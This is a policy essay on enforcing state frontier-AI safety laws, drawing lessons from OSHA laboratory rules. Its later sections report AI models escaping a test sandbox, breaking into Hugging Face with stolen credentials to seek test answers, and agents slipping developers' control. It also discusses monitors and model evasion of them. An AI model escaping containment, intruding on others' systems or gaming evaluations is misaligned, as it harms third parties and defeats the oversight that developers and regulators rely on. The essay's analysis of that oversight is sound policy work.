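Private auditors and government specialists could each do the work they do best. Private auditors, assigned by the regulator and paid from a common fund, could check each year whether a developer had kept its promises. Government specialists could test models' most dangerous abilities, judge whether the plan was adequate and re-check a sample of the private auditors' findings. Five developers would mean five annual audits and perhaps a few dozen major model assessments, which a well-funded agency could manage.

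The law must also say what happens when the assessors are late. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release, but a developer could go ahead without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan objects that the requirement would then be weakest when the agency was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. The extension should be short and require a written explanation, so that the agency could not block a release indefinitely by doing nothing.

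## Inspecting and penalising when the regulator knows less than the firm

An auditor can report that a developer has broken its promises, but punishing the developer is the government's job under the state AI laws. Many people doubt that an AI regulator could do this well, because the companies have more money, more experts and nearly all the evidence. OSHA has enforced the Laboratory Standard for decades with few inspectors, so its experience helps show which weaknesses matter.

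### How rarely an inspector visits

Federal and state agencies have 1,651 workplace safety inspectors for about 12 million workplaces, according to Gaulin's *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows*. The figures come from the 2026 edition of an annual report by the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US trade unions. Federal OSHA employs 618 of the inspectors and would need 191 years to visit every workplace in its jurisdiction once. The Kalmanovitz Initiative's *Kalmanovitz Practitioner Fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report* adds that the number of inspectors per worker is the lowest in at least 45 years.

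Even if all these inspectors visited only laboratories, each would have about 76 of the 125,636 facilities that OSHA counts. If they inspected laboratories at the average federal rate, they would visit about 660 a year. OSHA's maximum fine for a serious violation was $16,550 in 2025. A laboratory that broke the rule constantly and paid the maximum fine at every inspection would therefore pay an average of $87 a year.

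That calculation understates the risk to a laboratory that has just had an accident, because inspectors concentrate on dangerous workplaces and respond to complaints. Still, an ordinary laboratory has little reason to fear a fine, so if it follows its Chemical Hygiene Plan, the reason is more likely to be professional habit, pressure from an insurer or fear of hurting someone.

The ratio of inspectors to companies could be much higher for AI, which has only about five leading developers. An agency with 20 technical staff could assign four to each company and visit every month. A shortage of inspectors is therefore a poor objection to this kind of law. It would be harder to ensure that the inspectors were allowed in and understood what they saw.

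### What a random inspection changed

There is good evidence that inspections can reduce harm. Between 1996 and 2006, Cal/OSHA randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't.

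Random selection matters because inspectors usually go where people have been getting hurt, and a workplace that has had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, even without an inspection. The researchers also counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of employers' safety logs, since an inspection may prompt a firm to log injuries more carefully, which would make its record look worse.

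Inspected workplaces had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries over the year of the inspection and the four years after it, and the cost of their injuries fell by 26 per cent. The researchers valued the savings at roughly $355,000 per workplace. They found no sign that inspections reduced firms' employment or sales, damaged their credit ratings or put them out of business.

But at one visit every 191 years, only about 2.6 per cent of workplaces would have had an inspection in the past five years. Even if each visit reduced injuries by the full 9.4 per cent, total injuries across all workplaces would fall by only about a quarter of 1 per cent. The threat of a visit may also make uninspected firms more careful, but this comparison could not measure that effect. A regulator that inspected all five AI developers every year wouldn't have to rely on it.

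The study is weaker evidence about what inspectors would find at an AI company. An experienced inspector can see an unguarded saw or a missing handrail within minutes, but a monitoring system that misses one forbidden action in ten looks the same as a good one until somebody tests it. Catastrophes are also too rare for researchers to count the way they count injuries.

### The fire at UCLA

On 29 December 2008 Sheharbano (Sheri) Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was transferring tert-butyllithium with a syringe when the plunger came out. The liquid caught fire on contact with air and set her clothes alight. She was wearing a synthetic sweater and no laboratory coat. She died of her burns 18 days later.

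UCLA's own safety inspectors had visited the laboratory two months earlier and found more than a dozen deficiencies, including people working without laboratory coats. The laboratory had not corrected them all by the day of the fire. As at Texas Tech, the inspectors had identified a problem but lacked the power, or the will, to insist that someone fix it.

In May 2009 Cal/OSHA fined UCLA $31,875 for failing to train Sangji properly, failing to make sure she wore protective clothing and leaving known hazards uncorrected. A Cal/OSHA investigator later concluded that UCLA's safety practices were so defective that its Chemical Hygiene Plan effectively did not exist. The agency could act because California's workplace rules cover public universities and Sangji was an employee. An unpaid student doing the same experiment might not have had that protection.

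The fine was trivial for a university of UCLA's size. But in December 2011 the Los Angeles County district attorney charged the university's governing board and Patrick Harran, the chemistry professor who ran the laboratory, with felonies for wilfully violating safety standards. People who follow laboratory safety believed it was the first such prosecution of an American academic over a laboratory accident. Harran faced up to four and a half years in prison.

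Neither case reached a verdict. The university settled in July 2012, accepting responsibility for conditions in the laboratory, promising a detailed safety programme and endowing a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name. Harran agreed in 2014 to do 800 hours of community service and pay $10,000 to a burn centre. A court dismissed the charges against him in 2018.

The prosecution probably frightened professors elsewhere far more than the fine did, because a professor could go to prison, while the university would pay any fine. However, the prosecution took almost three years to begin and nearly ten to finish, and it began only after someone had died. An AI law that relied on prosecution would be very slow for an industry that releases new models every few weeks. Criminal charges make sense for the worst conduct, such as knowingly deceiving the regulator about a dangerous model, but the regulator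 also needs a measure it can use in the week it discovers a problem.

### Who enforces the AI laws

In each of the three states, an agency collects information and the attorney general can go to court. The deadlines and registration rules in the table are from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| State | Agency | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Registration by large developers |
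|---|---|---|---|
| California | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | None |
| New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Every two years |
| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | 72 hours | Every year |

In all three, the deadline falls to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

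None of these agencies develops AI. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. The Illinois agency has more relevant experience than its name suggests, because it also oversees radiation safety and monitors the state's nuclear power plants. New York's Department of Financial Services looks the most promising for routine supervision, because it already examines banks and insurers, charges them for the cost, and enforces rules on their computer security.

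California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has started to build some expertise. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that his office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". That is a sensible start, but a few such specialists can't reproduce a developer's tests on their own.

The agencies' legal powers are also weaker than OSHA's. Federal law lets an OSHA inspector enter a workplace, take samples and question employees in private, although an employer can insist on a warrant. The Illinois General Assembly arranged for its agency to receive reports but gave it no express power to enter a developer's offices, interview its engineers or run tests on its models. The only penalty the agency can impose itself, after a hearing, is $1,000 a day for failing to file the annual disclosure statement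 or to correct false information in it. The Attorney General must sue over almost everything else.

Some of these gaps would be cheap to close. If a state hired 30 specialists at a total cost of $500,000 a year each, far above normal public pay, it would spend $15 million a year, or $3 million for each of five developers. The state could charge the developers instead of taxpayers, as Illinois does. State pay scales may be a bigger obstacle than the money, and a legislature might have to exempt these jobs from them.

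States can also use outside expertise. The UK AI Security Institute has published Inspect, free software for testing what models can do. A state could use published tests to check a developer's results, or ask the institute or CAISI to train its staff. But both bodies rely on voluntary agreements with developers, so they would probably need the developers' permission, or a new law, to pass confidential findings to a state that might use them in court. The government review of new frontier models added by President Trump's June 2026 executive order is also voluntary. A state therefore needs its own right of access to models, even if outside experts do the testing.

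### California's first year

California's law has been in force longest, and the first public accusation that a developer had violated it came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it classed as "high" risk for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the watchdog group the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had left out safeguards its own framework required at that level. These safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do.

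OpenAI denied any breach. It said the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work alone for extended periods, and that the model had not shown such autonomy in tests. It also admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

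A court would find this dispute hard to settle because it would have to interpret a sentence that OpenAI wrote, then decide whether a model had an ability for which OpenAI says there is no conclusive test. A developer shouldn't benefit from its own unclear drafting, and a statute could prevent that by requiring courts to adopt the safer reading of any ambiguous passage in a framework. Courts often apply a similar rule in insurance law, reading an unclear policy against the insurer that wrote it.

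In July a much more serious event exposed a gap in the reporting rules. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their usual safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside. They moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They apparently reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems with the help of stolen credentials.

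Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own test. The firm knew less than its victim, which is a different problem from the usual worry that a regulator will know less than the firm. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident does nothing about a developer that doesn't monitor for incidents.

According to KQED, California did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. That exclusion is debatable, because the Illinois definition, which closely follows California's, exempts a model's deception of its developer only during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its evaluation to test hacking, not deception. But deception must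 be reported only if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

A drafter could avoid the argument by requiring a report whenever a model escapes from a test environment or enters someone else's computers without permission, even if no one is hurt. Illinois already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so a victim like Hugging Face could tell the state directly. If the definition of those incidents included escapes, the public could also report the ones that developers miss.

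OpenAI asked California in August to add rules to the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A coalition of 15 states had already demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. He said he was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

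### The lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, missed signs that the models had escaped, misled the public about its precautions, and failed to follow its own internal policies.

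The caption of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. This seems to have been a practical choice. The unfair competition law covers misleading statements to the public and lets a court order a company to change its behaviour. Nuisance law lets the state act against a danger to the community before the worst has happened. SB 53's main remedy is a fine, and its reporting duty may not have applied. The disadvantage of the older laws is that a court must decide from scratch what reasonable care means in testing an AI model. A framework with clear commitments would give the court a definite standard for judging the company's conduct.

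The dispute over information matters as much as the hacking. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is true, a state with a formal investigation, subpoena powers and worldwide press attention still could not get a full list of incidents in the first six or seven weeks.

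OpenAI denies being secretive. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes its spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports the company has published since the attack. He also said the suit appeared to "single out" OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. This last point has some merit. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and a regulator that punishes the companies that disclose most will discourage the others from disclosing.

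The law could reduce that problem by imposing little or no penalty on a developer that promptly reported an escape and fixed the cause, and a large penalty on one that hid an escape. The regulator would also need a right to inspect the logs of test environments, so that developers couldn't count on an unreported escape going unnoticed.

Private groups have chosen the same legal route. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other nonprofits joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. The groups seek a court order, not damages.

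### What a million-dollar fine is worth

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have the same limit for a first violation and allow up to $3 million for later ones. New York's legislature voted for limits of $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated them down.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. Over the quarter's 92 days, the company took in about $128,000 a minute, or $1 million in just under eight minutes. The table applies the same arithmetic to other maximum penalties, using OSHA's 2025 figures. For the EU, it assumes that annual revenue is four times this quarter's.

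| Penalty | Maximum | Anthropic's revenue over |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA, serious violation | $16,550 | 8 seconds |
| OSHA, wilful or repeated violation | $165,514 | 77 seconds |
| California, New York or Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU AI Act, provider of a general-purpose model | 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, or about $2 billion | 11 days |

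OSHA did not set its fines for companies of this size, which is why they look absurd in this table. For a testing laboratory with revenue of $2 million a year, OSHA's maximum fine of $16,550 is about three days' revenue. As a share of revenue, that is hundreds of times more than a state's maximum fine for a first violation by Anthropic.

To deter a violation, the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught should exceed what the company gains. Suppose a developer could release a model two weeks earlier by skipping a test its framework requires, and the model would raise its revenue by 5 per cent. At Anthropic's rate of revenue, the extra two weeks would bring in about $129 million. If the chance of detection were 50 per cent, the fine would have to be about $259 million. The developer would spend much of the extra revenue on computing, so the true gain is smaller, but a $1 million fine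 would be far too small on any plausible assumption.

The total fine depends on how a court counts violations. Bonta is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI defendants, which would come to only $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation per defendant. But courts can count by the number of misleading statements or the number of people who received them. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, under the unfair competition law and a related one, for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. An AI law should specify whether a month-long breach is one violation or thirty, because a developer can't otherwise tell whether it risks $1 million or $30 million.

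A percentage of revenue is the easiest way to fit the penalty to the firm, and the penalty would rise as developers grow. Filing a form late shouldn't cost a firm billions, so the statute could reserve the percentage for serious breaches such as releasing a model in defiance of the framework, hiding an incident or lying to the auditor. The law also needs a minimum in dollars, because a start-up with a dangerous model and almost no revenue would hardly notice a fine of 3 per cent.

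### Pressures other than fines

For a company this rich, a court order can matter more than a fine. If a judge barred a developer from testing hacking abilities until it had built a secure environment, the developer could not pay a fine worth a few minutes' revenue and continue testing. OSHA can use both fines and court orders. An inspector who finds a violation sets a date for correcting it, and the employer can face a further fine of up to $16,550 for each day it is late. If there is an imminent danger, OSHA can ask a federal court to stop the work. The state AI acts should include an equivalent power, so that an attorney general can get a court order without having to argue that a company is a public nuisance.

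California and Delaware also gained leverage over OpenAI because its 2025 restructuring needed their approval. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions they secured in return. One requires directors to consider only the company's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. This duty is stronger than anything in SB 53, but it applies only to OpenAI, and other states can't expect a similar opportunity.

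Bad publicity can be a powerful deterrent. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) studied OSHA's policy of issuing a press release when a fine exceeded a set amount. It compared cases just above and below that amount and found that nearby workplaces in the same industry improved after a press release. OSHA would have needed about 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement. An AI regulator could publish its findings in the same way at almost no cost.

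However, a local factory has to recruit workers who read about its accidents in the local paper, whereas AI developers sell to customers who may care more about what a model can do. The risk of losing customers deters firms from selling an unreliable product much more than from selling one that is dangerous to strangers. OpenAI said the July attack did not affect its customers' data or its services, so its customers had little selfish reason to leave. The attack harmed Hugging Face, and its success even showed customers how skilled the model was.

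Lawsuits could cost a developer far more than SB 53. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states sued the company on a single day in October, and that private plaintiffs filed five complaints that week. Many of the states' claims resemble earlier ones against Meta over teenagers' use of social media. But nobody can sue over a catastrophe that has not happened, even if a skipped test made it slightly more likely, so a penalty for breaking the plan has to cover that risk.

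### Whether Congress will override the states

This enforcement depends on federal law continuing to allow it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters then tried to add a similar clause to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general opposed it, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), and Congress left it out.

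In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal those laws, but a court can suspend them. The developer xAI asked a federal court to block Colorado's AI law, which deals with discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. In April 2026 a judge barred the state from enforcing the law until the court had ruled on that request. Faegre Drinker (2026) reported in June that enforcement was still on hold, even though Colorado had by then passed a much lighter version. A developer could try the same against a frontier AI law, and even a year's delay would cover several generations of models.

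A comprehensive federal bill was still before Congress in mid-November 2026, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The state laws remain in force for now.

A single federal regulator could hire one team of experts instead of three, use classified information and negotiate with foreign governments. But a federal law that cancelled the state laws and gave the new regulator no staff would leave the country with less enforcement than it has now. Congress could prevent this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal regulator had the staff and powers to enforce the federal rules. It could also let state attorneys general enforce those rules in court, as the federal law on children's online privacy already does.

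## Testing whether required plans reduce harm

Enforcement can make a developer follow its plan, but the plan may still prevent little harm. The Laboratory Standard has been in force since 1990, and nobody has shown whether it reduced accidents or illness. Researchers have measured the effects of similar rules in other workplaces, with mixed results.

### Laboratory accidents since 1990

The United States has no complete count of laboratory accidents. The government's main survey of workplace injuries groups employers by industry, so a university chemist's burn goes into the same total as a groundskeeper's broken ankle. Employers' injury logs also leave out students who are not on the payroll. By the time of its 2011 report on the Texas Tech explosion, the Chemical Safety Board had gathered information on 120 accidents in university laboratories since 2001. Such a list helps people learn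 how accidents happen, but it can't establish a trend, because nobody knows how many accidents went unrecorded.

Even a complete count of injuries would be hard to interpret without the number of hours people worked. Suppose a laboratory had four injuries in 1990 and six in 2000, while its staff's hours rose from 200,000 to 400,000. Its injury rate would have fallen from 2 to 1.5 per 100,000 hours, although the count went up. OSHA's estimates of the number of laboratory workers are too rough to use in calculating a national rate.

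A single laboratory's accident record is too short to show whether a required plan reduces harm. Mark Hermodson's department at Purdue had three accidents in the ten years before he complained about the rule. If nothing about the department's safety had changed, it would still have had about a 20 per cent chance of at most one accident in the next ten years. A dean could easily have mistaken that drop for an effect of the Chemical Hygiene Plan.

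The rule mainly addresses slow harm from repeated exposure, which is even harder to count because a cancer may appear decades later, after the worker has changed jobs several times. The same deadline also applied across the country, which left no similar laboratories without plans for comparison. Better equipment and the prosecution over Sheri Sangji's death may also have made laboratories safer. The Laboratory Standard may well have worked, but there is no good way to find out now.

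### California's written safety programmes

California offers a better test. Since July 1991, the state has required every employer to have a written Injury and Illness Prevention Program, which is much like a Chemical Hygiene Plan for ordinary workplaces. The employer must name the people responsible for the program, look for hazards and correct them, train staff, and investigate injuries. The requirement took effect five months after the deadline for laboratories to have Chemical Hygiene Plans.

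RAND published the first evaluation of this rule in 2012. In a 2011 draft of that study, *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program*, Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues describe two tests they applied to workplaces that Cal/OSHA had inspected. They left out farming and construction because of problems with the data.

One test compared injury records from before the inspection. If the programmes prevent injuries, workplaces that break the rule should have worse records than those that follow it. The researchers used employers' injury logs, injury reports sent to the state, and a score that insurers use to set premiums.

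Employers whom inspectors had cited for lacking the written document had better safety records in the logs and the insurance scores than employers with no violation. Employers cited for failing to carry out specific duties, especially training staff and investigating accidents, had worse records. The injury reports showed no significant difference for either group.

This suggests that an inspector can't tell much about a workplace's safety from whether it has the document. It doesn't show that writing a plan causes injuries, because inspectors mostly cited a missing document at small, non-union workplaces on a first visit, and those workplaces may have differed in other ways.

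The other test measured injury rates after inspectors cited employers. Rates fell by more than 20 per cent in the two years after a citation for failing to train workers, deal with hazards or investigate injuries, according to Medical Xpress' *Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds* (2012). That is about one fewer injury a year at a workplace with 100 employees. Mendeloff and colleagues found no effect when inspectors cited an employer only for the missing document.

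The 20 per cent figure comes from the employers' logs. The injury reports sent to the state showed no effect, but they had large gaps because employers faced no penalty for failing to send them. The improvement could also reflect recovery after an unusually bad year. The researchers reduced this problem by analysing inspections that followed accidents separately from the rest, and found improvements in both groups. However, the cited workplaces already had worse records than others, so some of their improvement may still have been a return to normal.

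Inspectors cited these specific failures in only about 5 per cent of inspections. In another 20 per cent they cited only the missing document, for which the average fine was $150. Most estimates of the value of preventing one injury fall between $15,000 and $50,000. John Mendeloff, who led the study, thought the rule had a small overall effect mainly because "inspectors often did not go beyond a review of the employer's written document".

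Cal/OSHA inspected 8,000 to 10,000 of more than 700,000 workplaces a year. Five per cent of 9,000 inspections is 450, or fewer than one workplace in 1,500, so it is unsurprising that RAND found no evidence that the state's rate of workplace deaths fell. Compliance also didn't improve among employers who hadn't yet been inspected, since inspectors were as likely to find a violation on a first visit in 2007 as in 1993. Employers they had already cited usually complied later.

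RAND suggested that inspectors who find a hazard or an injury should ask the employer, "Why weren't these prevented by your Injury and Illness Prevention Program?" An auditor of an AI developer could similarly start with something that went wrong, find the part of the plan that should have stopped it, and ask why it didn't. This would reveal more than checking that the plan covers all ten topics on California's list.

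### Plans to reduce toxic chemicals

In the 1990s, 14 states required factories that used toxic chemicals to review their production and write plans for reducing the risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared factories in those states with factories elsewhere, using records from just over 31,000 factories. Those that had to plan reduced the total weight of their toxic releases by more than the others. They were also more likely to cut pollution at its source, for example by using less of a chemical.

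Comparing states helps separate the effect of a planning law from changes that affected every state. Suppose releases fell by 40 per cent in states with a planning law and by 30 per cent in the rest (these numbers are invented). New technology or a recession might explain the 30 per cent, but the law could explain only the remaining 10 percentage points. Even that difference might have another cause, since a state that passes such a law may also have stricter inspectors or more active environmental groups.

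Bennear could use the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of factories' yearly releases. But the factories report those releases themselves, and a total in pounds counts a mild chemical the same as a deadly one. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of similar plans, notes that closer monitoring could push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A factory may appear to pollute more just because it has started measuring properly.

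This is still the most encouraging evidence for management-based regulation. In one respect it is also more comparable to the AI case than the injury studies are, because much of the harm from a factory's pollution falls on people outside the factory.

### Later studies, including null results

A later study of construction found a much larger effect than RAND did. *The Impact of IIPP Policies on Statewide Injury Rates in U.S. Construction* (Hamideh, Blatter and colleagues, 2014) followed plumbers, painters, electricians and roofers in 41 states from 1982 to 2008. It compared injury rates before and after each state required safety programmes, and controlled for changes in the economy and in workers' compensation. Where few workers belonged to unions, the requirement reduced injuries by an estimated 32 per cent, and injuries that led to lost work time by 38 per cent. The effect shrank as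 union membership rose.

The researchers attribute this to joint training schemes that unions and employers already ran, which did much the same job. That is plausible, but 32 per cent seems too high. OSHA, which wanted a national rule of this kind, predicted that the rule would reduce injuries across all industries by about 12 per cent. An earlier study of several states had estimated a reduction of between 4 and 13 per cent, and RAND researchers thought even that result depended too heavily on a few states.

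Hamideh and colleagues also had to guess how honestly employers reported injuries. They used the share of construction workers who were Hispanic as one indication, reasoning that these workers might be less willing to challenge an employer. This is a weak substitute for checking the reports. They did not study deaths, so they could not rule out that some states reported fewer injuries without being safer.

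Since 1994, Pennsylvania has offered firms a 5 per cent discount on workers' compensation insurance for having a certified safety committee of managers and workers, instead of requiring one (Liu, Burns and colleagues, *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, 2010). An earlier version of the study (2008) reports that injury rates fell no more at participating firms than at others. Among participants, however, rates fell more at firms that complied well than at those that complied badly.

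*Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program*, a more recent study that overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, had a similar result. Enrolling in the programme had only a weak and inconsistent association with injury rates. Firms that completed their action plans had up to 14 per cent fewer injuries that kept people off work, excluding COVID-19 cases. Some of that reduction may have come from firms handling claims differently, for instance by giving injured workers lighter duties so that their injuries no longer counted as lost time.

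In all three programmes that researchers could study firm by firm, having a document or joining a scheme had little or no visible effect on injuries, but firms that carried out the duties had fewer injuries. Those firms may simply be better managed, and might have had fewer injuries without the plans, so this pattern doesn't establish that following a plan prevents injuries. The strongest evidence that outside pressure itself reduces injuries is still the experiment with Cal/OSHA's random inspections.

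### How far the evidence applies to AI

California's experience is a warning against laws that require only a written plan. It is also a reason for some optimism, because an AI regulator would have few enough developers to check how well each one carried out its plan.

However, most workplace hazards are familiar. An employer cited for not training forklift drivers knows what to do next, and safety consultants can help. If an AI model learns to evade monitoring, its developer may not know how to fix the problem, and perhaps nobody does. Employers also bear part of the cost of an injury through insurance premiums and lost work, whereas an AI developer may lose very little when it harms strangers. These differences suggest that the same kind of plan would achieve less in AI unless the regulator also set some limits.

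The construction study suggests another reason to expect a small effect at first. The law added less where employers were already doing much of what it required. Most of the leading AI developers had published safety policies before any state required them to. A law that only requires them to have a policy will probably change little, except by making the policy harder to abandon. It could matter much more for a company that reaches the frontier without a policy.

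Evaluating the AI laws will also be harder than evaluating California's safety programmes or the pollution laws. A developer sells the same models in every state and is unlikely to run its tests more carefully for Illinois than for Texas, so researchers can't compare states the way Bennear did. They will have less data too, because the Illinois General Assembly exempted reports of critical safety incidents from public records requests. The state must publish a yearly summary starting in January 2029, but the summary will anonymise and combine the incidents, so researchers could not use it to find out whether developers with better plans had fewer incidents.

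Without comparison states, a regulator could still run experiments inside each company. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's models broke into outside systems in four cybersecurity tests because someone had misconfigured the test environment and connected it to the internet. Suppose a developer has 400 test environments. The regulator could choose 200 at random for an independent check of their network settings before use, and leave the other 200 to the developer's usual checks. Inspectors would then examine all 400.

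They might find a forbidden connection in 20 of the ordinary environments but only 8 of the specially checked ones. If the extra check did nothing, a difference that large would occur less than one time in twenty. The experiment would take weeks, and no environment would get less checking than it does now. It would test only one precaution, but a regulator could run several such experiments each year and drop the precautions that didn't work.

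### Why catastrophes can't be the measure

The laws aim to prevent catastrophes, but catastrophes are too rare for us to judge the laws by counting them. Suppose each of five developers has a 2 per cent chance of causing one in any year, and a new rule cuts that chance to 1 per cent. Over ten years, the expected number is 5 × 10 × 0.02, or 1, without the rule, and 0.5 with it.

Counting catastrophes over ten years would not reliably show whether the rule works. Suppose five developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and their risks are independent. If the rule does nothing, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent. If the rule halves the risk, the chance is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60 per cent, which still leaves about a 40 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe.

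If catastrophes would happen on average once every ten years without the rule, ten years without one would be weak evidence that the rule works. Someone who started out thinking it equally likely that the rule halved the risk or did nothing should then be about 62 per cent confident that it halved the risk. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement by the usual statistical standard, the regulator would have to wait about two centuries, by which time about 20 catastrophes would be expected without the rule.

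The actual situation is worse, because this calculation assumes that everyone knows the original risk was 2 per cent. The five developers also use similar methods, so one unforeseen weakness could affect them all at once. In addition, the models of 2036 will have little in common with those of 2026.

### Measures that can change sooner

Smaller failures happen often enough to compare their totals from year to year. If developers recorded 200 near misses in one year, chance alone would typically move the next year's total by about 14, so a fall to 100 would be easy to distinguish from chance. But it would be hard to tell whether the developers had become safer or were reporting fewer of their near misses.

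Workplace injury counts have the same problem. RAND's *States with Low Workplace Nonfatal Injury Rates Have High Fatality Rates* (2012) suggests that states with few reported injuries and many deaths probably under-report injuries. A death is much harder to hide than a sprained back. Mendeloff compared the injury figures to hospitals' reports of medical errors, where a higher number often means that staff report errors more honestly and have more chances to learn.

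Near misses would include a model escaping from a test environment, trying a forbidden command, or acting on an outside website without permission. A developer could reduce its count by defining near misses narrowly, looking for them less often, or discouraging reports. Running fewer tests would also lower the count, so the regulator would need to divide it by a measure of activity, such as the number of tasks that models carried out with internet access, just as injury rates divide injuries by hours worked.

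Planted incidents would help correct for poor detection. Suppose outsiders stage 100 harmless escapes in a quarter and the developer finds 60 of them. If it also found 30 real escapes that quarter, the true number was probably about 50. The estimate would be too low if real escapes were harder to detect than staged ones, which seems likely when a model acts to avoid detection. So the outsiders should use the hardest-to-detect examples they can find and keep changing them.

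**Time to detection** measures how long a failure goes unnoticed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and reported three break-ins. The search missed a set of records, and the company found a fourth break-in only in August, while gathering records to share with METR. The fourth had happened in January, about seven months earlier. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious.

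A regulator that rewarded a low average detection time would discourage developers from searching their old records for missed incidents. Suppose two developers each find ten incidents, each one day after it happened. One developer then searches its old records and finds an eleventh incident that is 210 days old. Its average rises from 1 day to 20 even though it did the more careful work, while the developer that stopped looking keeps an average of 1 day.

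A better measure would be the share of planted incidents that a developer finds within, say, seven days. Incidents it never finds would count as failures, so the developer would gain nothing by giving up a search. It could still cheat if staff learned where the incidents were planted, so the people who plant them shouldn't tell anyone on the monitoring team.

**Audit findings closed** would show whether a company fixes the problems that others point out. At Texas Tech and UCLA, inspectors had found violations that nobody corrected before the accidents. But a developer that closes 19 of 20 findings would score 95 per cent, even if the one left open was the only one that mattered. It could also press the auditor to list many trivial, easily fixed faults, or change a policy on paper and call the matter closed. The regulator should count serious findings separately and have someone recheck a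 random sample unannounced, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

**Drills passed** would measure whether staff can respond in an emergency. In one drill, a developer might have an hour to withdraw every permission from a model that appears to be copying its own weights. Companies could pass by choosing easy scenarios, rehearsing them, or running them on a weekday morning when their best engineers are working. Someone outside the company should therefore pick the scenario and the time, including some nights and weekends. A drill is also useful only if staff would make the same decision in a real emergency, when stopping the model would cost money.

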